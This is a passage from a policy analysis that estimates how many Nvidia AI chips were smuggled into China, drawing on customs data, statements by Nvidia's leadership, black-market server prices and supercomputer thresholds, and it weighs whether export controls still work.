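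Customs data provide a more independent test. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has a reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, while the Chinese importer has much less reason to hide the servers' origin. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so Malaysia alone could account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

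Two countries' customs records can also differ without any wrongdoing. If a server travels through Hong Kong, for example, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The mismatch makes the low end of Epoch AI's range less plausible but provides little evidence about the high end.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia does not seem to have responded directly to the 660,000 figure. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). The weight is not a strong argument, since smugglers can use air freight and many of the known cases involved much smaller servers or circuit boards.

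According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them. He gave no number. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The dispute is now more about how many chips reached China and how useful they are there. Nvidia calls building data centres from smuggled products a "nonstarter", partly because it does not repair such products. ChinaTalk also doubts that smuggled chips suit very large clusters, but considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair Nvidia hardware.

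### From a count of chips to a supercomputer

About 3,000 H100s make a supercomputer under the EAR, so the 466,000 physical chips would be enough for about 155, or fewer if many are A100s. Dividing the 660,000 H100-equivalents by 3,000 gives 220, which is too high because the legal threshold uses single- or double-precision speed. A B200 is far faster than an H100 at 8 bits but only slightly faster at single precision.

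Even 155 measures only quantity. The chips would also have to work together as one system, and Epoch AI's model has no information about buildings or networks. Most of the sales that reporters describe were small. Many sellers had a few dozen chips a month, and one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Larger deals include one for 2,000 chips and a sale of 2,400 H100s to a Chinese electrical appliance company. If that buyer put all 2,400 in one hall, they would fall short of the single-precision threshold but could exceed the double-precision one.

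The company that buys restricted servers may not be the one that uses them. *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding restricted hardware themselves. According to Chinese financing filings described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned servers from a drone distributor, which acquired them through a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. A researcher who traced those servers to the distributor would still not know who was training models on them.

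Public evidence on Chinese clusters does not suggest that most of the smuggled chips are in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, runs on Huawei's own chips and has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 466,000 chips would draw roughly 580 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites. Clusters of a few thousand chips are much easier to miss. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

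### Black-market prices

Smuggled chips were easy to find in July 2025. One distributor told the Financial Times that there was no shortage: "It's like a seafood market" (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*).

The price of a server with eight B300s, a later Blackwell chip, rose from roughly 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) by April 2026. The Next Web (2026) attributes the rise to the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder, tighter enforcement and strong demand. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price later passed 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), and that servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

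The reported normal US price of a B300 server ranges from $400,000, in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, to about $550,000. A Chinese buyer therefore paid two to nearly three times the US price. For a cluster of 3,000 B300s, the extra cost would be more than $200 million.

The prices suggest that enforcement reduced supply in 2026, but they do not show by how much, because demand was also rising and Chinese customs was holding up chips that Washington had approved. High prices also make smuggling more profitable for anyone still willing to risk it. They count against Nvidia's "nonstarter" argument, since companies would be unlikely to pay $1 million for an unsupported server that they could not run.

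### Whether leaky controls still work

CNAS concluded that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the controls. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end of the smuggling estimate and more than half at the high end.

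The case for the controls depends on what China would have bought without them. Once the US government began to consider H200 sales, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, about seven times the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years. Some applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, but the difference is large enough to suggest that smuggling met only a small part of demand.

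Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Including the median estimate for smuggled chips raises their share to about 8 per cent. Export controls don't fully explain the gap with the United States, because Chinese AI companies also have much less revenue to spend on chips.

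Chinese companies may get access to more chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. Citing delays in long-distance communication, it doubts that they can use these chips for large-scale training. This seems mistaken, since a training run inside one data centre in Johor does not have to wait for data from Beijing. Limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

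The controls probably hold back the largest Chinese projects most. If chips are sold in lots of 300, a laboratory that wanted 3,000 would need ten purchases, while a developer that wanted 100,000 would need more than 300, at black-market prices, and would have to maintain the machines without Nvidia's support.
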